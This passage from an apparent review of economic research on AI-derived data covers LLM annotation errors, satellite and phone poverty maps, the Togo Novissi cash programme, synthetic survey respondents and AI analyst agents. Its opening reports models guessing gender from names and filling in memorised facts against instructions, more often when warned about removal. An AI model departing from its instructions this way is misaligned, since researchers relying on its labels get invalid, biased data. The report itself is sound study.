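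When the text contradicted what the models had memorized about the celebrity, none of them gave the memorized answer. When the text was silent, Claude and Gemini correctly gave no occupation, age or country, but GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation 17% of the time. Adding a warning that annotators with low accuracy would be removed raised this to 26%, so a researcher who demanded accuracy would get more invalid labels. Nearly all the memorized answers were true of the celebrity, so checking them against outside facts would catch few of the invalid labels. In a study of company founders, a model that did this would give more complete data on famous founders than on obscure ones. If the famous founders were mostly men, the data on men would also be more complete.

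All three models sometimes guessed gender from the name, against instructions. When the text gave no clue, Gemini assigned a gender to 7% of people, Claude to 14% and GPT-5.6 Luna to 32%. Replacing each name with a neutral marker stopped the models from filling in facts from their training data and made them more reliable at reading gender from pronouns.

Wang and Song didn't vary race or dialect, so their results don't show whether newer models still mark down AAVE. If they do, masking names wouldn't fix it, because the dialect is in the text that the model has to label.

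## Do satellite and phone data measure poverty equally well for everyone?

Many of the world's poorest people leave little text for a language model to label, and their governments often have no recent record of their incomes, so economists increasingly study them using satellite images and phone records. An image shows a village's roofs and roads, and a phone log shows how often someone calls and from where. Both are proxies for poverty, and their relationship to it can differ between groups.

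A poverty map starts with a household survey, usually one of the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which interview households in small clusters, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood. Interviewers record possessions such as a television, a car or a flush toilet, and analysts combine the answers into a wealth index. Software turns satellite images of the whole country into numerical features. Researchers fit a model that predicts the index from these features in the surveyed places, then apply it to places that no interviewer visited.

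Some error enters the data before any modelling. According to *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025), the survey programme protects privacy by shifting each cluster's published location by up to 2 km in urban areas and 10 km in rural ones. A model may therefore learn from an image of the wrong village. The index also measures possessions, so a family's score may not fall when it loses its income.

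### Telling towns from villages

The standard cross-country test of these maps is *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023), which covers ten countries. In each country, the researchers trained a model on three-quarters of the places and used it to predict the wealth of the rest. Across whole countries, the rank correlation between predicted and true wealth, which is 1 when the map puts every place in the right order, was between 0.71 and 0.83. It was 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas and 0.40 to 0.82 within rural areas. In every country, the map did markedly worse within urban areas, rural areas or both than across the country as a whole.

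A wealth map can correlate strongly with true wealth across a whole country without distinguishing rich from poor within its cities. Suppose half of a country's places are urban, and every urban place is richer than every rural one. A map that only labels urban places rich and rural places poor would have a rank correlation of 0.87 with true wealth, even though it gives a slum and a rich suburb the same label.

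Aiken and colleagues tested how close real maps come to this by training a second model to predict only whether a place was urban, then ranking places by wealth using that prediction. The table shows six of the ten countries. Its last two columns come from a simulated programme that gives aid to the poorest fifth of places.

| | Rank correlation, predicted wealth | Rank correlation, predicted urbanisation | Rural share of aid, using true wealth | Rural share of aid, using the map |
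|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 0.83 | 0.74 | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| Honduras | 0.82 | 0.75 | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Nigeria | 0.83 | 0.72 | 93.1% | 90.7% |
| Kenya | 0.77 | 0.55 | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Philippines | 0.72 | 0.63 | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| United States | 0.71 | 0.24 | 50.0% | 52.1% |

In Honduras, a model that only identifies towns ranks places by wealth almost as well as one trained on wealth data. In Kenya and the United States, the model trained on wealth data detects much more than urbanisation.

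Small errors in the rural share of aid can matter a lot to the smaller group. In Peru, urban places should have received 2.6% of the aid but got 7.6%. In the Philippines, they should have received 9.7% but got 6.4%, so the urban poor lost a third of their share. The map also selected many of the wrong places. It identified 54% to 71% of the poorest fifth nationally, 38% to 73% in rural-only programmes, and 46% to 65% in urban-only ones.

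In all ten countries, the predictions overestimated the wealth of rural places and underestimated that of urban places. But when the predictions were used to rank places by wealth, rural places ranked too high in five countries and too low in three (Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States), with no clear difference in the other two.

Aiken and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing errors. First, predictions lie closer to the average than true wealth does, so poor villages look better off than they are and receive less aid. This error seems to dominate in most of the countries. Second, a model that treats buildings and roads as signs of wealth will miss poor people who live among them, which moves aid from towns to villages. This seems to have happened in the Philippines and the United States. When the team added random noise to true wealth instead of using the map, aid in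 these two countries shifted the other way, so random noise alone does not explain the maps' errors there. The explanation is less convincing for the United States, where urbanisation alone is a weak predictor of wealth.

They also tried two repairs. The first adds one constant to all urban predictions and a different constant to all rural ones, so that each group's average matches the survey. This always moved aid towards rural areas, which often brought the split closer to the right one but made it worse in the Philippines and the United States and created a new bias in Mexico. The second repair sets a separate cut-off for each group so that each gets its correct share of the aid. This worked in all ten countries, but it corrects only how many urban places get aid, and the aid may still go to the wrong ones. Both repairs also need an independent record of which places are urban. When the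 researchers used satellite predictions of urbanisation instead, neither repair helped much.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multidimensional Urban Poverty Representation with Satellite Imagery*, note that estimates based on urbanisation alone often correlate only weakly with poverty in cities, partly because bright lights at night may come from places where nobody lives. They trained a model on several signs of deprivation in very high-resolution images, and it beat existing methods in Cape Town, Dhaka and Phnom Penh.

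### Shrinkage

Shrinkage, the tendency of predictions to lie too close to the average, also affects studies that use a map to measure what a programme achieved. It results from training a model to make its errors small on average. For example, if an image suggests a wealth index of 80, but the training data contain one such place and thousands near 70, a prediction closer to 70 is likely to have a smaller error.

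Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, work out what this does to an estimate. They assume that

predicted wealth = k × true wealth + m + error

where k is a number between 0 and 1, m is a constant and the error averages zero. Now suppose a programme reaches randomly chosen villages, and an economist subtracts the average predicted wealth of the other villages from that of the programme villages. The constant m is in both averages, so it cancels. The error averages zero in both, so it disappears too. What remains is

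estimated effect = k × true effect

If k is 0.7, a programme that raises wealth by 10 points appears to raise it by 7.

The error is differential because it depends on true wealth, and it shrinks the measured gap between rich and poor. Suppose a model's prediction equals 9 plus 0.7 times the true wealth index. A poor district with a true index of 15 gets a prediction of 19.5, and a rich district at 45 gets 40.5, so a gap of 30 appears as 21. If the poverty line is 18, the map also counts the poor district as not poor.

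The obvious remedy is to reverse the formula. In *linear calibration*, the team that makes the map sets aside some surveyed places, regresses predicted wealth on true wealth to estimate k and m, and publishes

corrected wealth = (predicted wealth − m) / k

The effect goes from 7 points back to 10. The method's main advantage is that economists who later use the map don't need a survey of their own. Prediction-powered inference, explained in a later section, needs fresh survey data for each study.

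Linear calibration can't improve the choice of who gets aid, because stretching every prediction by the same factor leaves the places in the same order. It also magnifies the random error in each prediction, by 43% if k is 0.7, and assumes that one k fits everyone. Suppose k is 0.8 in villages and 0.5 in towns, and a programme raises wealth by 10 points in both. The map shows gains of 8 and 5. Dividing both by an overall k of 0.7 gives 11.4 and 7.1, so the programme still appears to work 60% better in villages. A separate k for each group would fix this, if each group had enough surveyed places to estimate it.

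The error must also be unrelated to the programme being evaluated. If a programme installs street lights, and the model uses light at night to estimate wealth, the programme will appear to make people richer even if their incomes don't change.

*Tweedie's correction* drops the assumption that all predictions shrink by the same rule. It adjusts each one according to how quickly predictions become more or less common around that value:

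corrected wealth = (predicted wealth + σ² × slope of the log density) / k

Here σ² is the variance of the error, and the density describes how common each predicted value is. The method assumes that the error follows a bell curve, has the same spread at all levels of wealth and is unrelated to true wealth and the programme.

Pettersson and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation with 51 known effects. A slope of 1 in this table means that estimated effects grow one for one with true effects:

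| Method | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.535 | 0.48 |
| Retraining the model to penalise shrinkage | 0.641 | 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference with 10% fresh data | 0.985 | 0.19 |
| Linear calibration | 1.008 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie's correction | 0.995 | 0.04 |

They then used surveys of about 69,000 clusters in Africa, where their models explained around three-quarters of the variation in wealth and k averaged 0.79. Tweedie's correction raised the slope for regional averages from 0.83 to 0.90, and to 0.99 in regions with at least 100 clusters. They also estimated the wealth gap between areas with and without World Bank or Chinese aid projects, for 29 combinations of funder and sector. The correction reduced the average error in these gaps from 0.69 to 0.57 index points. The gaps don't measure the effects of aid. Areas with Chinese transport projects, for example,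 were 20 points richer than others, presumably largely because of where the projects went.

The proof for Tweedie's correction doesn't match these tests. It uses a separate density for each group, so the slope term averages to zero within a group and only dividing by k can change an estimated effect. The researchers set k to 1 in their tests to isolate the slope term, yet the estimated effects still changed. This may be because they estimated the density from their training data instead of from each group. The sign of the slope term is also puzzling. Adding the term as printed would pull predictions towards the crowded middle, where shrinkage had already put them, but in the published results the predictions for overestimated regions moved down. The test results support the team's code more than its printed formula, so the code is the better starting point for anyone who wants to use the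 method.

Pettersson and colleagues warn that shrinkage isn't the only problem. Areas with World Bank communications projects were 0.5 points richer than others, but the uncorrected map showed a gap of 1.6 points. Shrinkage makes gaps smaller, so something else must have caused that error.

### Novissi

Phone records can distinguish between people in the same village, which a satellite map can't. Togo relied on this in 2020, when it expanded Novissi, a cash programme for people who had lost income in the pandemic. The programme had begun with informal workers around the capital, and the government now wanted to reach the rural poor. It had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, hadn't asked about wealth.

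*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* describes an aid system that Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) helped to build in Togo. They used a satellite map to find the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. They then surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers thought to live there and trained a model to predict a subscriber's poverty from hundreds of features of their phone use, such as calls at night, places visited and mobile payments. People registered by phone, and those with the lowest predicted consumption received money by phone.

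The budget covered 29% of registrants, so the evaluation asks what share of the poorest 29% each way of choosing recipients would have missed:

| Way of choosing recipients | Rural programme | Hypothetical national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
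| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal occupations, as in the capital | 78% | 76% |
| Means test based on assets and family traits | no data | 37% |

The phone model missed more than half of the poorest people, but it was still the best option the government had for the rural programme. Its lead there may be somewhat overstated. The phone survey couldn't measure consumption, so the researchers defined the truly poor with a formula based on possessions and family traits, and they had trained the phone model to predict the score from the same formula. In the national test, which used measured consumption, the model's lead over choosing the poorest cantons fell from 14 points to 2, and paying farm workers did slightly better than the model. Performance also varied between regions of Togo, according to *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction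 Models?* (2022).

These error rates leave out people without phones. In the 2018–2019 survey, 65% of adults had a phone, but in rural areas only 33% of women did, compared with 71% of men. Households that gave interviewers a phone number consumed $2.56 per person a day, while those that didn't consumed $1.75. Phone sharing helped somewhat, because several people could register through one phone if each had their own SIM card. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) counts 485,977 SIM cards registered between November 2020 and August 2021.

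More people dropped out for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. About 40% of registered voters in the eligible areas tried to sign up, and 72% of them succeeded, after an average of four attempts. The algorithm then correctly identified 47% of the poorest. If these steps were unrelated, the programme would have reached about 14 in every 100 of the poorest voters, compared with 29 if the algorithm had been perfect.

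Aiken and colleagues also found that the phone model didn't systematically exclude women more often than men, or particular ethnic groups, though its accuracy differed slightly between groups. But they could check only the 4,171 of 6,171 surveyed households whose numbers matched phone records, and they didn't know which family member used the number. The audit therefore can't show what happened to a woman who had no phone, or whose husband held the only one.

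One possible remedy is to prioritise households without phones. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) tests this rule in Afghanistan. This approach requires someone to find those households, which a phone-only programme can't do.

Supporters of phone-based aid reply that it should be compared with what a government could actually have done instead. They are right about Togo in 2020, where the means test in the last row of the table needed a register that didn't exist, and waiting for one would have left people without money during a lockdown. But the comparison has to include every feasible option, such as the occupation rule, and it changes over time. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, precision fell by 10% to 14%, nearly as much as the method had gained over choosing recipients by area.

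A government handing out emergency aid has to choose someone, so it can reasonably use phone data if the alternatives are worse. That reasoning doesn't apply to research. An economist who uses phone records to estimate the poverty gap between women and men needs an estimate close to the true gap, even if the only other available estimate is worse. She can report the estimate with its likely error, or say that the question can't be answered with the data.

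### Tests from 2026

Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, combined phone and satellite data for 13,985 small areas of Sri Lanka. The data date from 2012 and 2013, so the study tests the method rather than describing poverty today. Their map identified 83% of the poorest quarter of areas, compared with 45% for simply ranking areas by how dark they were at night. But its rank correlation with true wealth was 0.76 within rural areas and 0.52 within urban ones, so even with phone data, the map ranked urban areas less accurately. One likely reason is that all 1,925 areas the researchers labelled poor for training were rural, so the model had no examples of poor urban areas.

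The map's accuracy also varied by location. When the researchers trained it on eight provinces and applied it to the ninth, it found 94% of the poorest quarter of areas in the rich Western Province but only 46% in the war-affected Northern Province. Errors were 11% larger in the third of areas that differed most from their neighbours than in the third that differed least. The areas that differed most include rich enclaves as well as poor ones, so the figure doesn't show how often the map missed poor people with rich neighbours.

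The wealth index was itself a weak guide to who was short of money. It identified 17 of the 25 districts with the most poverty as measured by consumption, so even a map that reproduced the index perfectly would have missed the other eight.

Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, examined how far wealth predictions for individual neighbourhoods can be trusted, using about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. Their model explained 75% of the variation in wealth, close to the best published result. But its predictions for individual neighbourhoods were imprecise. On a wealth index from 0 to 100, the range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten was typically 28.7 points wide. For an average neighbourhood, a range that wide runs from homes with basic floors and few durable goods to homes with televisions and refrigerators. With the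 poverty line set at 20, the model misclassified 20% of poor neighbourhoods as not poor and 13% of the others as poor.

Their solution is for the model to classify a neighbourhood only if the whole range lies on one side of the poverty line, after an adjustment that limits wrong answers to 5% of poor neighbourhoods and 5% of the others. This classified 69% of neighbourhoods, and surveyors would visit the rest. In simulations for 17 countries, a version of this rule delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than surveying everyone or paying everyone.

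The 5% limit holds for poor neighbourhoods as a whole but may fail for a particular group. If a minority lives in a fifth of the poor neighbourhoods and all the mistakes occur there, a quarter of those neighbourhoods could miss out on aid they should have had. Pettersson and colleagues say that separate limits should be possible where survey data exist for each group, but they haven't tested this.

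### Fewer surveys to learn from

All of these corrections depend on household surveys, which governments and donors are cutting. The United States ended its support for the DHS in February 2025, after 40 years. According to Brookings' *An ode to the Demographic and Health Survey program*, this immediately affected work in 25 countries and disrupted the latest survey round in 18 of them. A $39 million grant from the Gates Foundation kept the programme going on a smaller scale, and 15 surveys were under way in May 2026, PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports. The grant ends in 2028, and nobody has found a long-term replacement.

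Budget cuts are also disrupting national surveys. *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), by the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, draws on a United Nations budget survey of statistical offices in 130 low- and middle-income countries. Of the 65 offices that gave usable answers, 45 had lost funding since January 2025, including all 11 from low-income countries. The cuts affected 181 surveys, cancelling about one in six and delaying about three in ten. Only half of the offices replied, so these figures may not represent the rest.

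Maps can fill some of the gaps, but a model trained elsewhere may fit a country poorly. Togo's canton map came from a model trained on surveys in neighbouring countries, and the map's estimates had a correlation of 0.57 with consumption in Togo's own survey. Part of the mismatch may come from the survey, which had too few households in each canton to be representative. The cuts also affect the poorest countries most, and these have the fewest alternatives to maps. Satellites will still collect new images of those countries, but without a recent survey researchers can't estimate k there or check for which groups the map is wrong.

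## Can simulated respondents stand in for the people they describe?

Satellite images and phone logs can show what people own and do, but not what they think of a pension reform or how they would respond to a new tax. Economists normally have to survey people to find out, which is slow and expensive, so some researchers now put the questions to a language model instead. A *synthetic respondent* is a language model prompted to answer a survey as a described person would.

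The simplest description is demographic, such as a 45-year-old woman in Ohio who rents her home, earns $30,000 a year and votes Republican. The model gets the same prompt for everyone who fits that description. To make a *digital twin*, researchers give the model one real person's answers to earlier questions, sometimes hundreds of them, and have it predict how that person would answer a new one.

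A model can complete in minutes a survey that would take months to run. It also doesn't get tired, so a researcher can try ten versions of a policy on the same respondents. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) point out in *Synthetic Personalities* that she can also sort digital twins afterwards into whatever groups she wants to compare. Companies already sell panels of synthetic respondents.

Argyle and co-authors showed in 2023 that a model given demographic descriptions could reproduce patterns of opinion found in American political surveys, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026). In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings came close to those in a real survey, but its answers varied less than real respondents' answers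 and changed depending on how the prompt was worded and when it was run.

### The Columbia mega-study

The largest test of twins so far is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Peng, Gui and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University. They used a panel of Americans who had already spent over two hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They created each person's twin by giving GPT-4.1 all of that person's answers. The people and their twins then answered the same new questions in 19 studies, and the researchers had registered the plans for these studies in advance. The studies involved 1,784 people and measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to apply for a particular job.

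Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers have twins who also give higher answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
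| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A correlation of 0.20 means the twins captured about 4% of the variation between people. The hundreds of personal answers improved the correlation but added almost nothing to accuracy. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen using the example of two people with similar demographics who answer 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The twins put the two people in the right order, but each answer is still one point off.

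People are also hard to predict by any method. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on real answers to the same questions, and its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with data from 650 people. The model needed data from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. Twins are therefore of some use when nobody has yet answered a question, but a model trained on a modest survey can predict answers as well.

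The researchers trained another model to predict each twin's accuracy from the demographics of the person it copied. Accuracy was lower for people with less education and lower incomes, for people with strong political views than for moderates, and for people whose religious attendance was unusually high or low. The researchers don't highlight race, but *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a report on a Pew Research Center test, finds that digital twins are especially error-prone for Black adults and Republicans.

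The pattern holds beyond a single panel. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared demographic personas from three leading models with ten surveys in the United States and Canada. The personas were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Many of these people are also the hardest to reach with an ordinary survey, so a researcher who used synthetic respondents to fill the gaps would be relying on them mainly for the groups they represent less accurately.

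The twins' answers also favoured algorithmic hiring and paying taxes for healthcare more than people's answers did, and on factual questions the twins tended to be correct even when the person was wrong. Suppose 60% of graduates and 40% of other customers understand a bank's overdraft fee. If every twin answers correctly, a study that uses twins to learn who misunderstands the fee will find no gap between the two groups.

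### More favourable results

Twins have done better elsewhere. Kinzinger and Hartmann built them for 500 members of a long-running German household panel and tested them on 183 questions whose answers the models hadn't seen. The best of their 60 combinations of model and method reached a correlation of 0.59. One likely reason for the higher correlation is that the questions came from the same panel as the answers used to build the twins, while the Columbia team ran new studies.

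An earlier study by Joon Sung Park and co-authors gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans to create a twin of each person. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that the twins' accuracy on a standard social survey was 83% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, compared with 74% for twins based on demographics alone. Peng and colleagues note that the interview study calculated correlations across questions for each person, while theirs calculated them across people for each question. The first kind can be high even for a twin built without any information about the individual, because some statements are popular with nearly everyone and others with hardly anyone. An economist who wants to know who would buy a product or support a policy needs the second kind.

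In the Netherlands, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that digital personas were about equally accurate for men and women, and across ages and stages of family life. That comparison doesn't cover income, education or race, so it doesn't contradict the American results. Accuracy was lowest for people with rare patterns of answers. On one set of questions, a model with no information about the respondents matched 48% of their answers exactly, and the best persona matched 54%.

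### Right averages, wrong gaps

A set of twins can match a population's average opinion and still be badly wrong about its groups. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a question about a new benefit, and 70% of group A and 40% of group B support it. Three sets of twins might give these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Average | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70% | 40% | 55% | 30 points |
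| Twins that flatten the gap | 58% | 52% | 55% | 6 points |
| Twins that reverse it | 52% | 58% | 55% | −6 points |
| Twins that exaggerate it | 90% | 20% | 55% | 70 points |

All three sets have the correct average. In the flattened case, the errors are −12 points for group A and +12 for group B, which cancel in the average but produce a 24-point error in the gap between the groups. Errors about a small group are even easier to miss because, like errors on texts in a minority dialect, they barely change the average.

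Peng and colleagues also found that, across the whole sample, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This was because the twins' answers stayed too close to what the model would have answered with no information about the person.

### Giving a model someone else's profile

Companies and researchers often validate synthetic respondents by checking whether they reproduce known differences between groups. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested whether such differences come from the individual's answers or from the demographic label in the prompt. They used two US surveys, a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality and a 2023 survey on national identity. They ran eleven downloadable models on both surveys and three commercial models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, on the Pew survey.

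Each model received eight of a respondent's earlier answers and had to predict others. In one condition, it also received the respondent's demographic profile, with 15 facts such as income, race and religion. In another, the researchers shuffled the profiles, so a rich person's answers might be paired with a poor person's profile. They then grouped the predictions twice, once by the respondents' real demographics and once by the profile in the prompt.

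If the models relied on the person's answers, sorting by the real person would bring out the real differences between groups. If they relied on the label, sorting by the false profile would. The table gives the share of real group differences in the Pew survey that the typical (median) downloadable model reproduced:

| What the model received | How the predictions were grouped | Real differences reproduced |
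|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers only | Real characteristics | 23% |
| Earlier answers and own profile | Real characteristics | 42% |
| Earlier answers and a stranger's profile | Real characteristics | 12% |
| Earlier answers and a stranger's profile | Profile in the prompt | 36% |

The false label produced nearly as many of the expected differences as the true one, most clearly for income. Respondents earning at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000–50,000 to own shares, bonds or funds outside a retirement account. With shuffled profiles, the predicted gap was 51 points between people labelled with these two incomes, but only 2 points between people who actually had them.

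A model that follows labels can still get the gap between rich and poor people right if it has learned how the two groups differ on average, even if it has learned nothing about the individuals. Wang and colleagues also gave the shuffled profiles to an ordinary statistical model they had trained on people's answers. It followed the labels too, but made more use of what each person had said.

So it matters whether the model represents each group correctly. Wang and colleagues sorted the Pew questions into those about people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, and those about their attitudes, such as what the government should do about inequality. With the correct profiles, the typical model reproduced 76% of the group differences in circumstances but only 22% of those in attitudes. The statistical model reproduced 92% and 77%, so the information needed to do better was available. The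 researchers sorted the questions after the fact, by reading them, but the contrast is large. Even when groups' attitudes differed by at least 20 points, the typical model reproduced only about a third of the differences.

Most of the differences that the models failed to reproduce shrank towards zero. Real white respondents were 20 percentage points more likely than Black respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a priority for the federal government. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, even though the prompt stated each person's race. An economist using those answers would conclude that Black and white Americans largely agree on this question.

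The models reversed other differences between groups. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that providing an adequate retirement income is not the federal government's responsibility, but in seven models' responses, atheists were more likely to say so. In the national identity survey, almost half of the differences by ethnic origin that the models detected were in the wrong direction. A common stereotype may be overriding the real pattern in such cases, though the study can't trace what a model learned from its training text.

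Larger models did somewhat better. The best models, including commercial ones, reproduced about 60% of the differences in the Pew survey, while the statistical model reproduced 82%. A lower average error did not guarantee better conclusions. For one model, adding the correct profiles reduced the average error in group differences but reversed the direction of 104 more of them.

### Flattened or exaggerated

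Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found the opposite error in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They gave four models demographic descriptions of people from an American survey and a survey of 63 countries, and the models made gaps between groups two to four times too large. For example, people's politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. A company using the models to choose which group to target would have chosen the wrong one in at least half of cases.

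Suchecki and Florès reached a similar result with 14,000 Europeans, each matched to a synthetic respondent with the same characteristics and personal values. These attributes explained 19% of the variation in people's answers, but in the synthetic answers they produced variation equal to 47% of the total human variation for one model and 62% for the other. Repeated runs restored only about an eighth of the missing individual variation.

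Simulated responses can make a group's members look too alike while also making the group look too different from others. In the last row of the earlier table, 90% of group A and 20% of group B support the benefit, so the simulated members of each group agree with one another more than the real ones do, and the gap between the groups is too wide. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warned in 2025 that models used in place of human participants can misportray identity groups and flatten them, meaning that they make a group's members look more alike than they are. Wang, Shan and Ku use "flattening" for gaps between groups that shrink. A study that checks for only one of these errors can miss the other.

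How researchers collect answers probably explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a model gives members of group A a 60% chance of supporting a policy and members of group B a 40% chance. Averaging these probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did, gives a gap of 20 points. If researchers instead ask each synthetic respondent for one answer, and the model always gives the more likely one, everyone in A supports the policy and nobody in B does. The Pew test collected one answer per twin. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that its synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

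Ratto found that models shrink differences between groups on some topics and exaggerate them on others, and that two models can distort the same group in different ways on the same question. The models also erased group differences in access to services, so they don't preserve every difference in circumstances. Overall, their answers for each group were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average. Because these distortions vary, a researcher can't correct them by scaling every gap by the same factor, as she might with a poverty map.

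### What each use requires

Defenders of synthetic respondents mostly propose more modest uses than replacing a survey. One is piloting, or trying out a questionnaire before real people answer it. Suchecki and Florès support this use despite their results, and Jia and colleagues suggest using personas to find questions that most people will answer similarly. In a pilot, the simulated answers need to reveal only some of the problems, because people will answer the final version. But a model that interprets every question correctly won't reveal which ones are confusing, so the researcher still needs to try the questionnaire on some people with little schooling.

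Researchers who use simulated respondents to estimate a national average need evidence that the model does well on similar questions that weren't in its training data. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people and could benefit from this finding, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model's training data included many polls about Trump.

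Comparing groups requires much more. The researcher needs to show that the model reproduces the size and direction of real gaps on questions of the same type, separately for each characteristic she wants to study. She could also shuffle the profiles to measure how much the results depend on labels. Suchecki and Florès think synthetic respondents can support comparisons of broad groups, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that even these comparisons are risky unless they are checked against real answers. Researchers can do this only for questions that people have already answered, while the main attraction of synthetic respondents is that they can answer new ones.

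The most promising use in research is to combine simulated answers with a human sample (a later section explains the methods). Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a study in which this reduced the survey data needed by 25% to 80% in two experiments on consumer choice. For a simple average, the reduction depends on how well the simulated answers correlate with real ones. With the Columbia study's correlation of 0.20, even unlimited simulated answers would make a survey of 500 people only about as precise as one of 520. With the German twins' correlation of 0.59, it would be as precise as one of about 770.

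The human sample also has to include enough people from each group. A random sample of 500 will contain about 50 members of a group that makes up a tenth of the population. If 40% of them support a policy, the margin of error is about 14 points, which is too wide to tell whether the twins' answers match the group's.

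## What does an AI agent add when it chooses the analysis itself?

In the work described so far, software linked, labelled or simulated the data, and an economist then decided how to analyse them. An *AI analyst* is a language-model agent that chooses the analysis itself, writes and runs the code, and reports the result. In August 2026, Jason Furman built a system that turns a topic, often a single line, into a finished economics paper without further human help. Furman's *AI-Generated Economics Papers* presents five of these papers as unverified experiments. Most economists who disclose AI use still describe more limited uses. In the National Bureau of Economic Research's methods series, where disclosure rose most sharply, Wallsten found that authors used AI mainly for drafting and coding.

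### What the agent decides

A *specification* is the full set of choices that defines an analysis. Suppose someone gives an agent a survey of workers and asks whether women earn less than men. The agent has to decide whether to include part-time workers, how to handle blank answers, how finely to divide occupations and ethnic groups, which characteristics to hold constant, what kind of regression to run and how to calculate the uncertainty. If each of these six choices has three reasonable options, there are 729 possible specifications.

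Economists face the same choices as an AI agent, and some of their routine solutions make groups harder to see. An agent that learned from economists' code will probably repeat those solutions.

Most statistical software drops incomplete rows by default. Suppose a regression uses ten variables, each missing at random for 3% of office workers and 10% of casual workers. The regression then keeps 74% of the office workers but only 35% of the casual workers. Every control the agent adds removes more casual workers, so an analysis that looks more careful may cover fewer of the people with incomplete records.

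An agent may also merge small groups into "other" to get steadier estimates, which can create a false trend. Suppose "other" combines a group that earns $30,000 on average with one that earns $70,000. If the poorer group shrinks from half of the category to a quarter, the category's average income rises from $50,000 to $60,000, although neither group's average has changed.

Reporting only the average can hide harm. If a training course raises earnings by $1,000 for 80% of participants and lowers them by $1,500 for the rest, the average gain is $500. If an abstract gives only that figure, the course looks like a success, and readers need the subgroup results in a later section to learn that a fifth of the participants earned less because of it.

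### Controlling for the job

The choice of controls can change a result more than any of these. Take a labour market with two jobs, in which women earn 5% less than men in each job and mostly hold the lower-paid one:

| | Lower-paid job | Higher-paid job | Average hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's hourly pay | $20.00 | $30.00 | $28.00 |
| Women's hourly pay | $19.00 | $28.50 | $20.90 |
| Share of men in the job | 20% | 80% | |
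| Share of women in the job | 80% | 20% | |

The average woman earns $7.10 an hour less than the average man, a gap of 25%. If the agent controls for the job, it reports a gap of 5%, which is how much less women earn than men who do the same job. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions.

If women held the two jobs in the same proportions as men, they would earn $26.60 on average, $1.40 less than men. The other $5.70 of the gap exists because a larger share of women hold the lower-paid job. If employers turn women away from the higher-paid job because they are women, discrimination affects which job women hold as well as their wage, and controlling for the job removes most of the effect of discrimination from the estimate. If women and men end up in different jobs for reasons unrelated to employers, the 25% figure overstates what employers are responsible for. The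 survey can't distinguish between these cases because it records the jobs people hold but not the ones they applied for.

The control can distort even the narrower comparison. Suppose employers hire women for the higher-paid job only if they are exceptionally productive. The women in that job are then more productive than the men, so the 5% gap understates how much less the women earn than equally productive men.

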